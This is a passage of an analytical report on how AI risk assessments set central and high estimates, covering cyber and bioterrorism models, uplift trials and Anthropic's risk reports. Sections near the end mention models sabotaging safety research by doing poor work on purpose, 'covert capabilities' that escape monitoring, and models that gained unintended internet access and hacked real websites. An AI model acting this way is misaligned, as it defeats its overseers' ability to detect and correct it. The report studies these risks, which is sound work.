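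Murray and colleagues use a mixture, with every expert equally likely to be picked. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the bioterrorism estimates, and reports the median of their figures for each of the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. A mixture includes the disagreement between experts in the uncertainty, while a median of 95th percentiles shows what a typical expert considers high. If experts disagree widely, that median can be well below what some of them consider likely.

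I think the mixture is usually the better choice for a bounding case, since a lone expert who expects much more damage may know something that the others don't. But in any panel of fewer than twenty, each member has more than 5% of the weight, so one person can determine the 95th percentile alone, and that person may have made a mistake. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Analysts who use a mixture should recalculate the bounding case without each expert in turn, and say so if it depends on one of them.

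### Central and high figures in four AI risk models

The four models already mentioned use quite different methods to set their central and high figures. Murray and colleagues cover nine kinds of cyberattack, and Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra cybercrime that a single AI model could cause. The reports on worms and bioterrorism both come from GovAI, a non-profit research organisation.

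| Model | Central figure | High figure | How the high figure was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Mean damage with AI, divided by mean damage without it | Top of the error bar | 75th percentile of simulated damage with AI, divided by the same baseline mean |
| Anterola and colleagues | $67.9 billion a year | $135.8 billion a year | One input at the top of its 90% interval, the rest unchanged |
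| Halstead and Righetti | Median expected damage | Top of a 90% interval | 95th percentile |
| Righetti | Median of 14,000 expected deaths a year | 305,000 expected deaths a year | 95th percentile of the simulation |

The error bars in the nine cyber scenarios cover only the middle half of the simulated results, so a quarter of the results are above the top of the bar, too many for a bounding case. In a skewed distribution, the top of the bar can even be below the central figure. In the dental clinic example, the 75th percentile is about $320,000 and the mean is about $450,000. Murray and colleagues got the same pattern from their human experts on ransomware, where the mean was above the whole error bar. They also plot the full distributions, which show the tails getting heavier as AI improves, but readers would have to work out a bounding case from the curves.

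For the other eight scenarios, they replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. But its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the human figure. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts. High figures for those eight scenarios are therefore probably too low.

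Narrow ranges also affected the central figures. In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of late 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ones. In the earlier example of their formula for the mean, a best guess of 20 and a range from 10 to 150 gave a mean of 40. Keeping the same best guess but narrowing the range to between 15 and 30 lowers the mean to about 21.

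They describe all of these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola and colleagues calculate their $67.9 billion figure using a single number for each input, with no simulation. They consider Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, and assume that anyone can pay to use it online. For each of ten types of attack, they multiply the number of extra attempts by the success rate and the harm per success. For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, giving $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten runs.

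Anterola and colleagues get their high and low figures by changing only the baseline, which is the amount of cybercrime that would happen without AI. Their central value for the baseline is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All their other figures are proportional to it, so the extra harm ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The $135.8 billion leaves out the uncertainty about extra attempts and success rates, so it is not a 95th percentile. If these two were each as uncertain as the baseline, and all three were independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% range for the result would be about 54-fold instead of tenfold. They acknowledge that they have not yet done the simulation their method calls for.

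Some of the omitted inputs have only a modest effect on the total. The 60% success rate comes from just ten runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. Using those two limits for the two types of attack that depend on the rate gives totals of about $58 billion and $76 billion. The range is not wider because nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from simpler attacks, such as phishing and email fraud. But that division is an assumption of the model, so it is not evidence that simple attacks are the main danger.

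Their most reliable conclusion is that even the low estimate of the extra harm, $13.6 billion, is far above $1 billion, an amount that California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk. A low estimate that exceeds a limit can show that a risk is serious, just as a high estimate below the limit can show that it isn't. The comparison is loose, though, because the laws refer to a single incident, and most of the $13.6 billion would come from many small attacks. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. If these cancelled out all the extra harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion of the $67.9 billion would remain.

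Both GovAI reports use 90% intervals, so their high figures are 95th percentiles, but their central figures are medians rather than means. The difference matters most for bioterrorism, where the distribution of expected deaths is very skewed. If that distribution is close to lognormal, its mean is roughly four to six times the median of 14,000, or about 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. Someone weighing the cost of safeguards against the lives they would save should use the mean, but the phrase "expected deaths" could lead them to mistake 14,000 for the mean.

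The report on worms has several figures that a reader could take for the bounding case. According to the risk model, the assumed improvement in AI would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also give wide 90% intervals, so the $10 billion is not an upper bound. They estimate that worse versions of two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, could have caused around $100 billion of damage. WannaCry had an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers had tried to limit it to Ukraine. The $100 billion is an estimate for one very bad attack, with no probability attached, while the 90% intervals describe uncertainty about expected annual damage.

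Righetti varies the scenario as well as the percentile. If AI systems could also help identify dangerous new viruses, the median would rise from 14,000 expected deaths a year to 50,000, and the 95th percentile from 305,000 to 984,000. The median in this more dangerous scenario is far below the 95th percentile in the milder one, so uncertainty about the inputs affects the result more than the extra capability does.

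## How is a bounding case taken from an uplift trial?

Risk models of AI misuse need an estimate of how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Experts can guess it, but researchers can also measure something close to it by randomly assigning volunteers to do a harmless version of the task with or without AI. An analyst who wants a high figure from such a trial could look at how the strongest participants did, or add an allowance for what the trial couldn't capture, such as better tools, longer practice and newer models. She could also use the upper end of the interval for the average uplift, which is the only one of these figures that comes from the statistics alone.

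### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial by the research non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with no protocols or human guidance. The main outcome was completing a "core sequence" of three tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

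Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With nine successes in total, luck matters a great deal. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23. An analyst can calculate how much room this leaves from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

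SE = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Here a and b are the successes in the two groups, and m and n are the group sizes. With 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76, the standard error is 0.65. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better with small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes 1, so reading it as "no uplift" ignores the values between 1 and 2.62.

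Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.62, the upper end for the ratio, gives 17%, but the data don't support a success rate that high. A true ratio of 2.62 fits the results best if the true rates were about 3.2% without AI and 8.4% with it, which would mean that chance raised the internet group's result and lowered the AI group's. An interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

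### Three intervals from one trial

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA. Successes on single tasks were more common. For example, 69% of the AI group completed the cell culture task, against 55% of the internet group. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it uses these results to improve its estimates for the rarer outcomes.

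| Uplift | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79× | 0.24× to 2.62× |
| Core sequence, from the model | 1.32× | 0.69× to 2.35× |
| A "typical" single task, from the model | 1.42× | 0.74× to 2.62× |

The 1.42 in the paper's abstract is a prediction for one task of this general kind, though it is easy to mistake for the uplift on the whole sequence. The difference matters because ratios multiply along a chain of tasks. If three independent tasks each had an uplift of 2.62×, the uplift for completing all three would be 18×. The model's direct estimate for the core sequence is much lower, probably in part because the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). It is a coincidence that two rows have the same upper end of 2.62.

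For the core sequence, an analyst can use 2.35× as the bounding case if they accept the model, or 2.62× if they don't. The choice hardly affects the high figure, but it moves the central estimate from a slight loss to a modest gain. The team chose the model after seeing that the main result was uninformative, which is a reason to print the raw figures beside the modelled ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the modelled range of 0.69× to 2.4× next to the raw percentages.

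### What forecasters expected

In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, a ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 15 percentage points. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, that the trial's result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

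They had good reason to if they were thinking about absolute numbers. A 15-point gain is far outside the interval for the difference, and 27% is about five times the AI group's actual success rate. But the forecast ratio of 2.25 is inside all three intervals in the table. The forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for novices, with or without AI. A risk model that multiplies an unaided success rate by an uplift ratio should therefore use a lower unaided rate, but the trial gives much weaker grounds for lowering the top of the ratio's range.

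### A fourfold uplift on a low base

A computer-based study with AI models of the same generation had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

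Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. Few readers would guess this from the ratio "4.16 times more accurate".

The 4.16 figure is probably an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues label their interval as one for an odds ratio, and dividing the reported accuracies, 17% by 5%, gives only 3.4. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported 17%, whereas multiplying 5% itself by 4.16 gives 21%. Converting the interval in the same way, with the baseline held at 5%, gives an accuracy of 12% to 27%, or an uplift of 2.4× to 5.3×. An analyst who used 6.87× as the bounding case for a ratio of success rates would overstate the bound by nearly a third.

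Results for individual tests show how the ratio and the difference can disagree:

| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4× | 23 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0× | 31 points |
| DNA fragment design, a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7× | 61 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9× | −5 points |

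AI helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test when uplift is measured as a ratio, but it helped nearly three times as much on the coding task when uplift is measured as a difference. In Long-Form Virology, the novices without AI scored 58%, so even a perfect score with AI would have been an uplift of only 1.7×. The researchers had given all the participants the key scientific paper, which may be why AI added nothing. A large ratio is possible only when people do badly without AI, so a report that gives only the ratio omits the unaided score, which is the figure that most limits it.

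The two studies are compatible because answering questions about biology and keeping cells alive are different skills. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Planning and laboratory work are separate steps in a risk model, and each needs its own central estimate and bounding case.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

AI developers run smaller trials before releasing a model. Anthropic describes one in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document on the models' abilities and risks. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25% ± 13%. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63% ± 13%, and those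 who used Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports uplifts of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic compared these uplift figures with two thresholds from its analysis of the threat. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Both models were below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged that Opus 4, unlike Sonnet 4, was close enough that it could not rule out the need for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards.

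The description of the trial does not define the ±. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants varied. It could also be the margin of a 95% confidence interval for the group's average, or the standard error of that average, which is about half as wide as the margin. Each reading gives a different interval for the uplift. The table assumes nine people in each group for the standard deviation, and uses the same logarithmic approximation as before:

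| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

For Opus 4, the upper end is above 2.8× whatever the ± means, so Anthropic's caution was justified. For Sonnet 4, the upper end is below 2.8× only if the ± is a standard deviation, so a reader can't tell from the published figures whether the trial supports Anthropic's decision on that model. Anthropic also relied on other evidence for Sonnet 4, including interviews of the model by biosecurity experts.

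If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the correct upper end for Opus 4 is 4.4×. Dividing the top of one range by the bottom of the other (76% by 12%) gives 6.3×, which is too high because it combines two extreme values, an error known as compounded conservatism.

No model could have reached the 5× threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score with AI would be an uplift of only 4×. (The table has higher values because the true control average may be below 25%.) Anthropic gives an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Developers who set thresholds like these should state the control score they are assuming.

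The ratio also compares rubric scores, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not 2.5 times as likely to work. All the participants made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how uplift in an evaluation translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

### The strongest participants

An analyst might base the bounding case on the most capable participants, since they may be more of a concern than the average one. But comparing the best results in each group can make the uplift look smaller, because strong participants do better unaided. If the ± in Anthropic's trial is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, the 95th-percentile score is 84% with Opus 4 and 46% without it. The difference is still 38 points, but the ratio falls from 2.5× to 1.8×.

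Comparing the top 5% of each group can become meaningless when the outcome is yes or no. In the Active Site trial, everyone in the top 5% of both the AI group and the internet group completed the core sequence, so the uplift between them is exactly 1×.

Zhang and colleagues report scores for the top half of performers alongside the averages. These scores are useful for judging what a capable novice might achieve, but some people are in the top half because they had a good day or an easy set of questions. An analyst could check for this by testing the same people again, since scores that were partly luck would fall.

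A better approach is to define the strong group before the trial, for example by experience in biology or with AI. Hong and colleagues compared such groups in the cell culture task, the only one of the later tasks with enough successes. They found no significant evidence that the benefit of AI depended on biology experience, reasoning ability or earlier use of AI, and participants who used AI more did not succeed more often. But the trial was small and its subgroups were smaller, so these non-significant results are only weak evidence against a subgroup that benefits much more.

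The trial included no experts, so it could not measure uplift for them. The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting trials of expert uplift now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define. Until someone runs those trials, a high figure for experts is a judgement, and a report should label it as one.

### An allowance for what the trial left out

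A confidence interval accounts for chance in who was assigned to each group and who succeeded, but not for the possibility that the trial measured the wrong thing. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. They left statistical errors out of their classification of problems because the interviewees' difficulties were mostly about whether a study measured the intended effect and whether the result applied to other people and conditions.

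Several features of the Active Site trial could make the real uplift larger than the measured one:

- Participants had four hours of training in using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, which might have helped them to find out why an experiment had failed.
- They used general-purpose models. Specialised biology tools that make fewer errors have appeared since.
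- Most of the models date from the first half of 2025. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28, and newer models may help more.
- Four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI, although leaving them out did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that this kind of leakage is hard to prevent now that search engines include AI.

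Other features made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A real novice would probably succeed less often, but the effect on the ratio is unclear because the obstacles affect people with and without AI. The METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

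Zhang and colleagues also tested the AI models alone, which gives a way to measure part of the allowance. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%. Better use of AI could therefore have nearly doubled the novices' scores. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, it could have raised them by a factor of 1.4. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 28%, higher than the best model alone, which scored 21%. This method works only for tasks that a model can do alone, which excludes most laboratory work.

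For everything else, the analyst has to ask experts. Suppose they think that more practice and newer models would multiply the uplift by 1.5, with 3 as the top of a 95% interval. Multiplying that 3 by the trial's modelled upper end of 2.35 gives about 7×, which is too high for the same reason as the 6.3× above. If both factors are roughly lognormal and independent, a simulation gives an upper end of about 4.8×.

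The 4.8× figure is a reasonable bounding case for today's risk, but it would be about half as high without the experts' guess. A report should print 2.35× as the trial's own upper end and 4.8× as the figure that includes the experts' allowance, so that readers who disagree with the experts can substitute their own factor.

Anthropic put its safety margin in the threshold and left the estimate unchanged. It considers written planning a much weaker proxy for a real attack than its threat analysis assumed, but applied a similar limit of 2.8× to be conservative.

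### Equivalence tests

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that AI has no effect and check whether the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption. A small trial will usually fail to reject it, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "safe" benefits from running small trials. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers assume the effect is at least as large as some margin and have to gather enough evidence to reject that.

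The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for an effect above the margin and one for an effect equally far in the other direction. For misuse, the upper test matters. At the usual 5% level, a trial passes it if the top of the 90% interval is below the margin. For the raw counts in the Active Site trial, the top of that interval is about 2.2×, so the trial would pass with a margin of 5× (the example Vaccaro and colleagues use) or 2.8× (Anthropic's) but fail with a margin of 2×.

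Whether the result counts as a pass depends on the margin, and Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful. A margin chosen after the results are in has very little value, because whoever chooses it could pick 2.5× to get a pass or 2× to get a fail.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol on volunteers, argues that neither hypothesis tests nor statistical power makes sense for uplift studies. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes people's work instead, and argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer. The Active Site trial partly supports this view. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and a pass-or-fail result would omit this information about how AI helps. But Anthropic did need an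 answer in May 2025, when it had to decide which safeguards to apply to two models. It could not have learned from a description of the participants' behaviour whether an uplift above 2.8× was still plausible.

### Enough participants for the smallest uplift that matters

Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues propose 95% power for the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, well above the 80% common in behavioural research. The number of participants this requires depends heavily on how often people succeed unaided. These are approximate group sizes for a one-sided test at the 5% level:

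| Unaided success rate | To detect 5× | To detect 2.8× | To detect 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 45 | 160 | 440 |
| 1% | 390 | 1,240 | 3,200 |

The Active Site trial had 76 or 77 people in each group, which was enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too few to detect a doubling. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

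Researchers must also guess the unaided success rate before they start. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people in each group for 90% power. The rate they observed without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would be a rise to about 17%. The trial would therefore have missed a real effect of that size more than a quarter of the time.

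One solution is to measure an outcome that is more common than complete success. Active Site notes that differences are easier to detect in single tasks and sub-steps, but that these are less direct proxies for finishing the whole sequence. A trial that measures them can therefore have a narrower interval, but for an outcome that matters less.

Larger trials also take time that developers rarely have. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it wouldn't help with models that anyone can download and keep.

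When a trial has to be small, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to make clear what the trial does and does not have the power to show. Reporting the upper end of the interval does this in a form most readers can use.

### Thresholds set in advance

Preregistration means recording the outcomes and the analysis before seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to host a secure register, so that independent reviewers could check plans too sensitive to publish. According to the METR post, preregistered predictions were a very useful reference point. Without them, for instance, it would be easy to claim afterwards that everybody had expected a null result.

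Plans for a new kind of experiment usually have to change. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test because there were too few successes for it. They also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target, because the materials they had supplied made that target unrealistic. The trial would have been worse without these changes, and the researchers made both before learning which participants were in which group, so the changes couldn't favour either group.

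A developer who preregisters a threshold also has to specify which figure will be compared with it. Both of Anthropic's models pass if the central estimate has to be below 2.8×, but if the upper end of the 95% interval has to be, Opus 4 fails and Sonnet 4's result depends on what the ± means. An advantage of the upper-end rule is that a small trial is harder to pass, because its interval is wider, so a developer who believes a model is safe has a reason to recruit more people.

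The drawback is that a developer who can't afford a large trial would have to apply strict safeguards to a harmless model. The METR post also warns against basing a decision on any one trial alone, since each covers a single threat. A trial's result is only one input to the overall risk ratings that a developer publishes, such as the "very low but not negligible" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The post advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because reliable ones take months to develop.

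## What do AI developers' risk reports give now?

Anthropic states its overall risk ratings in words, such as "very low but not negligible." Readers have to guess which probabilities the phrase covers, so it is neither a numerical central estimate nor a numerical bounding case. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish numbers, but mostly for inputs such as test scores, uplift ratios and survey answers. When they aren't sure whether a model has become dangerous, they sometimes act as though it has, which works like a bounding case without a number.

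### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic rated four threats in its first Risk Report, in February 2026:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model, such as altering the results of safety research | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that dangerously speeds up technology | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

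Anthropic's summary of these ratings has no probabilities, percentiles or time periods. Two readers could both accept a rating of "very low" even if one takes it to mean one in a thousand a year and the other one in a million. "Not negligible" adds a lower limit that is just as vague. The rating for new weapons is the closest to a pair of figures, since "low" could be the central estimate and "substantial uncertainty" could mean that the risk may be higher, but Anthropic doesn't indicate how much higher.

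Some of the reasoning does involve numbers. Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, but this figure describes how much damage successful sabotage would do, not how likely it is. Anthropic also gives a bounding case for one small part of the problem, a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It considers this unlikely to more than quadruple the time a particular experiment takes. It gives no best guess beside the fourfold figure and no way to convert a delay into a probability of catastrophe.

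For automated research, Anthropic considers the probabilities hard to assess and writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". That suggests people in the company hold different estimates, but Anthropic published only one rating, "very low".

Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less demanding. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, which they can do without calculating anything.

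Anthropic gives two assessments of each threat: the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A reader could mistake these for a central and a high assessment of the same risk. For sabotage and automated research, both have the same rating.

Ratings in words are also hard to compare over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The wording would have been accurate both times even if the risk had doubled or halved in between.

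### Why the rating rose in August

In its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". This category replaces the sabotage category from February and covers models that act unethically or against the values Anthropic intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic believed its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It chose the higher one because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

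Anthropic's best guess therefore seems to have stayed at "very low", and the published "low" includes an allowance for being wrong. The published rating was closer to a central estimate in February and closer to a bounding case by August, but readers can't tell that from the rating alone. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presents the change as an increase in risk, which is an understandable conclusion for a reader who sees only "very low" followed by "low".

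A small change of wording can make as much difference as Anthropic's revision. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave the sabotage risk as "low, but not negligible", leaving out "very". This put the risk one category higher, a change Anthropic itself made six months later. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* kept the full phrase.

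Anthropic also asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report using internal messages and documents. The review, which Anthropic published, describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, a disagreement that a one-word rating can't show.

Anthropic also revised one of February's ratings. It had discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and produced roughly 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic used another model to search the exchanges for harmful biological content, and its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate safety tests. They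 found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now rates the weapons risk in February as "low".

A numerical bounding case might not have helped with this error. The February assessment didn't include the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a 95th percentile calculated from its assumptions would have left them out too. Anthropic acknowledges that the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

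### The August breakdown of expected harm

The August report contains something that the February one did not, a formula for the risk from misalignment. Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. For the eight routes to catastrophe that it examines, it divides the harm between three types of misalignment and breaks each into three factors:

expected harm = Σ (probability of occurrence × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented)

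Σ means that the products for the three types are added together. Anthropic then argues for each part in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a broad range of situations | Very unlikely to occur | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

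In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the formula is an accounting identity, true by definition, but says he doesn't know how to use it. The difficulty is that ratings given in words can't be multiplied. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% to 1%, and "somewhat likely" prevention leaves 20% to 50% of the harm, the product for the second row is between 0.02% and 0.5% of the harm such misalignment could do, a 25-fold range even with fairly narrow readings of both terms.

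The formula is useful for showing which claims the rating depends on, so critics can dispute them one at a time. It also allows a simple check, because a total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic separately rates one part, the risk that somebody engineers misalignment on purpose, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total must then be at least "low", whether or not Anthropic was being cautious about the rest.

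Several factors in the formula depend on the same claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. If that claim is wrong, serious misalignment is more likely to exist unnoticed, and Anthropic is less likely to prevent the harm. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

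Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If it is true, broad misalignment has a probability of 0.1% and 20% of the harm gets past Anthropic's defences, which gives a product of 0.02%. If it is false, the two figures are 5% and 90%, which gives 4.5%. The weighted average is about 0.24%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case that the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately before multiplying would give only 0.08%. With dependent inputs like these, "very low" could be correct for the most probable situation and still much too low for the expected harm.

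There is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only in a later review, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February report gives a numerical range for one kind of uplift. Sixteen members of the company's technical staff estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, and their answers ran from 30% (1.3×) to 700% (8×), with a median of 100% (2×).

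The 8× figure is only the highest answer from a small group, so it is not a reliable bounding case. Even a random sample of 16 people has a 44% chance of including nobody from the top 5% of the population (0.95^16), so the 95th percentile could be above 8× or well below it. The range also tends to widen as more people answer, so a survey of 160 staff would probably have a higher maximum even if the AI had the same effect.

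The range is even less informative about the uncertainty of the median. For a random sample of 16, an interval from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest answer would contain the true median about 98% of the time. Anthropic published only the two extremes and the median, so readers can't construct that interval.

The 16 answers could differ for several reasons. Someone who writes routine code all day may really gain more from the model than someone who plans experiments. Others may have misjudged their own speed, or described their best afternoon with the model when asked about their whole job.

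A large gain for one person may not make the company much faster. If half of a project is coding and that half becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, which is an overall speed-up of about 1.8×.

The median is also easy to misread because a 100% productivity gain looks like it meets Anthropic's threshold for dangerous automated research, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, Anthropic thinks Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

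All the staff who gave an estimate in the survey thought the model helped them, and they disagreed enormously about how much. Their answers are useful for deciding what to measure next, but they can't bound the model's effect on AI progress.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic relied on another question in the same survey for its "very low" rating of automated research. It had few better options, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its automated tests. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, could replace such a researcher, and reported that none of them believed it could.

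METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises both the survey and the argument Anthropic built on it. The most serious problem for a bounding case is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked this box whether they put the probability at 1% or 45%, so the question can't support any upper limit below 50%, which is far from "very low". METR recommends adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

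METR had several other objections:

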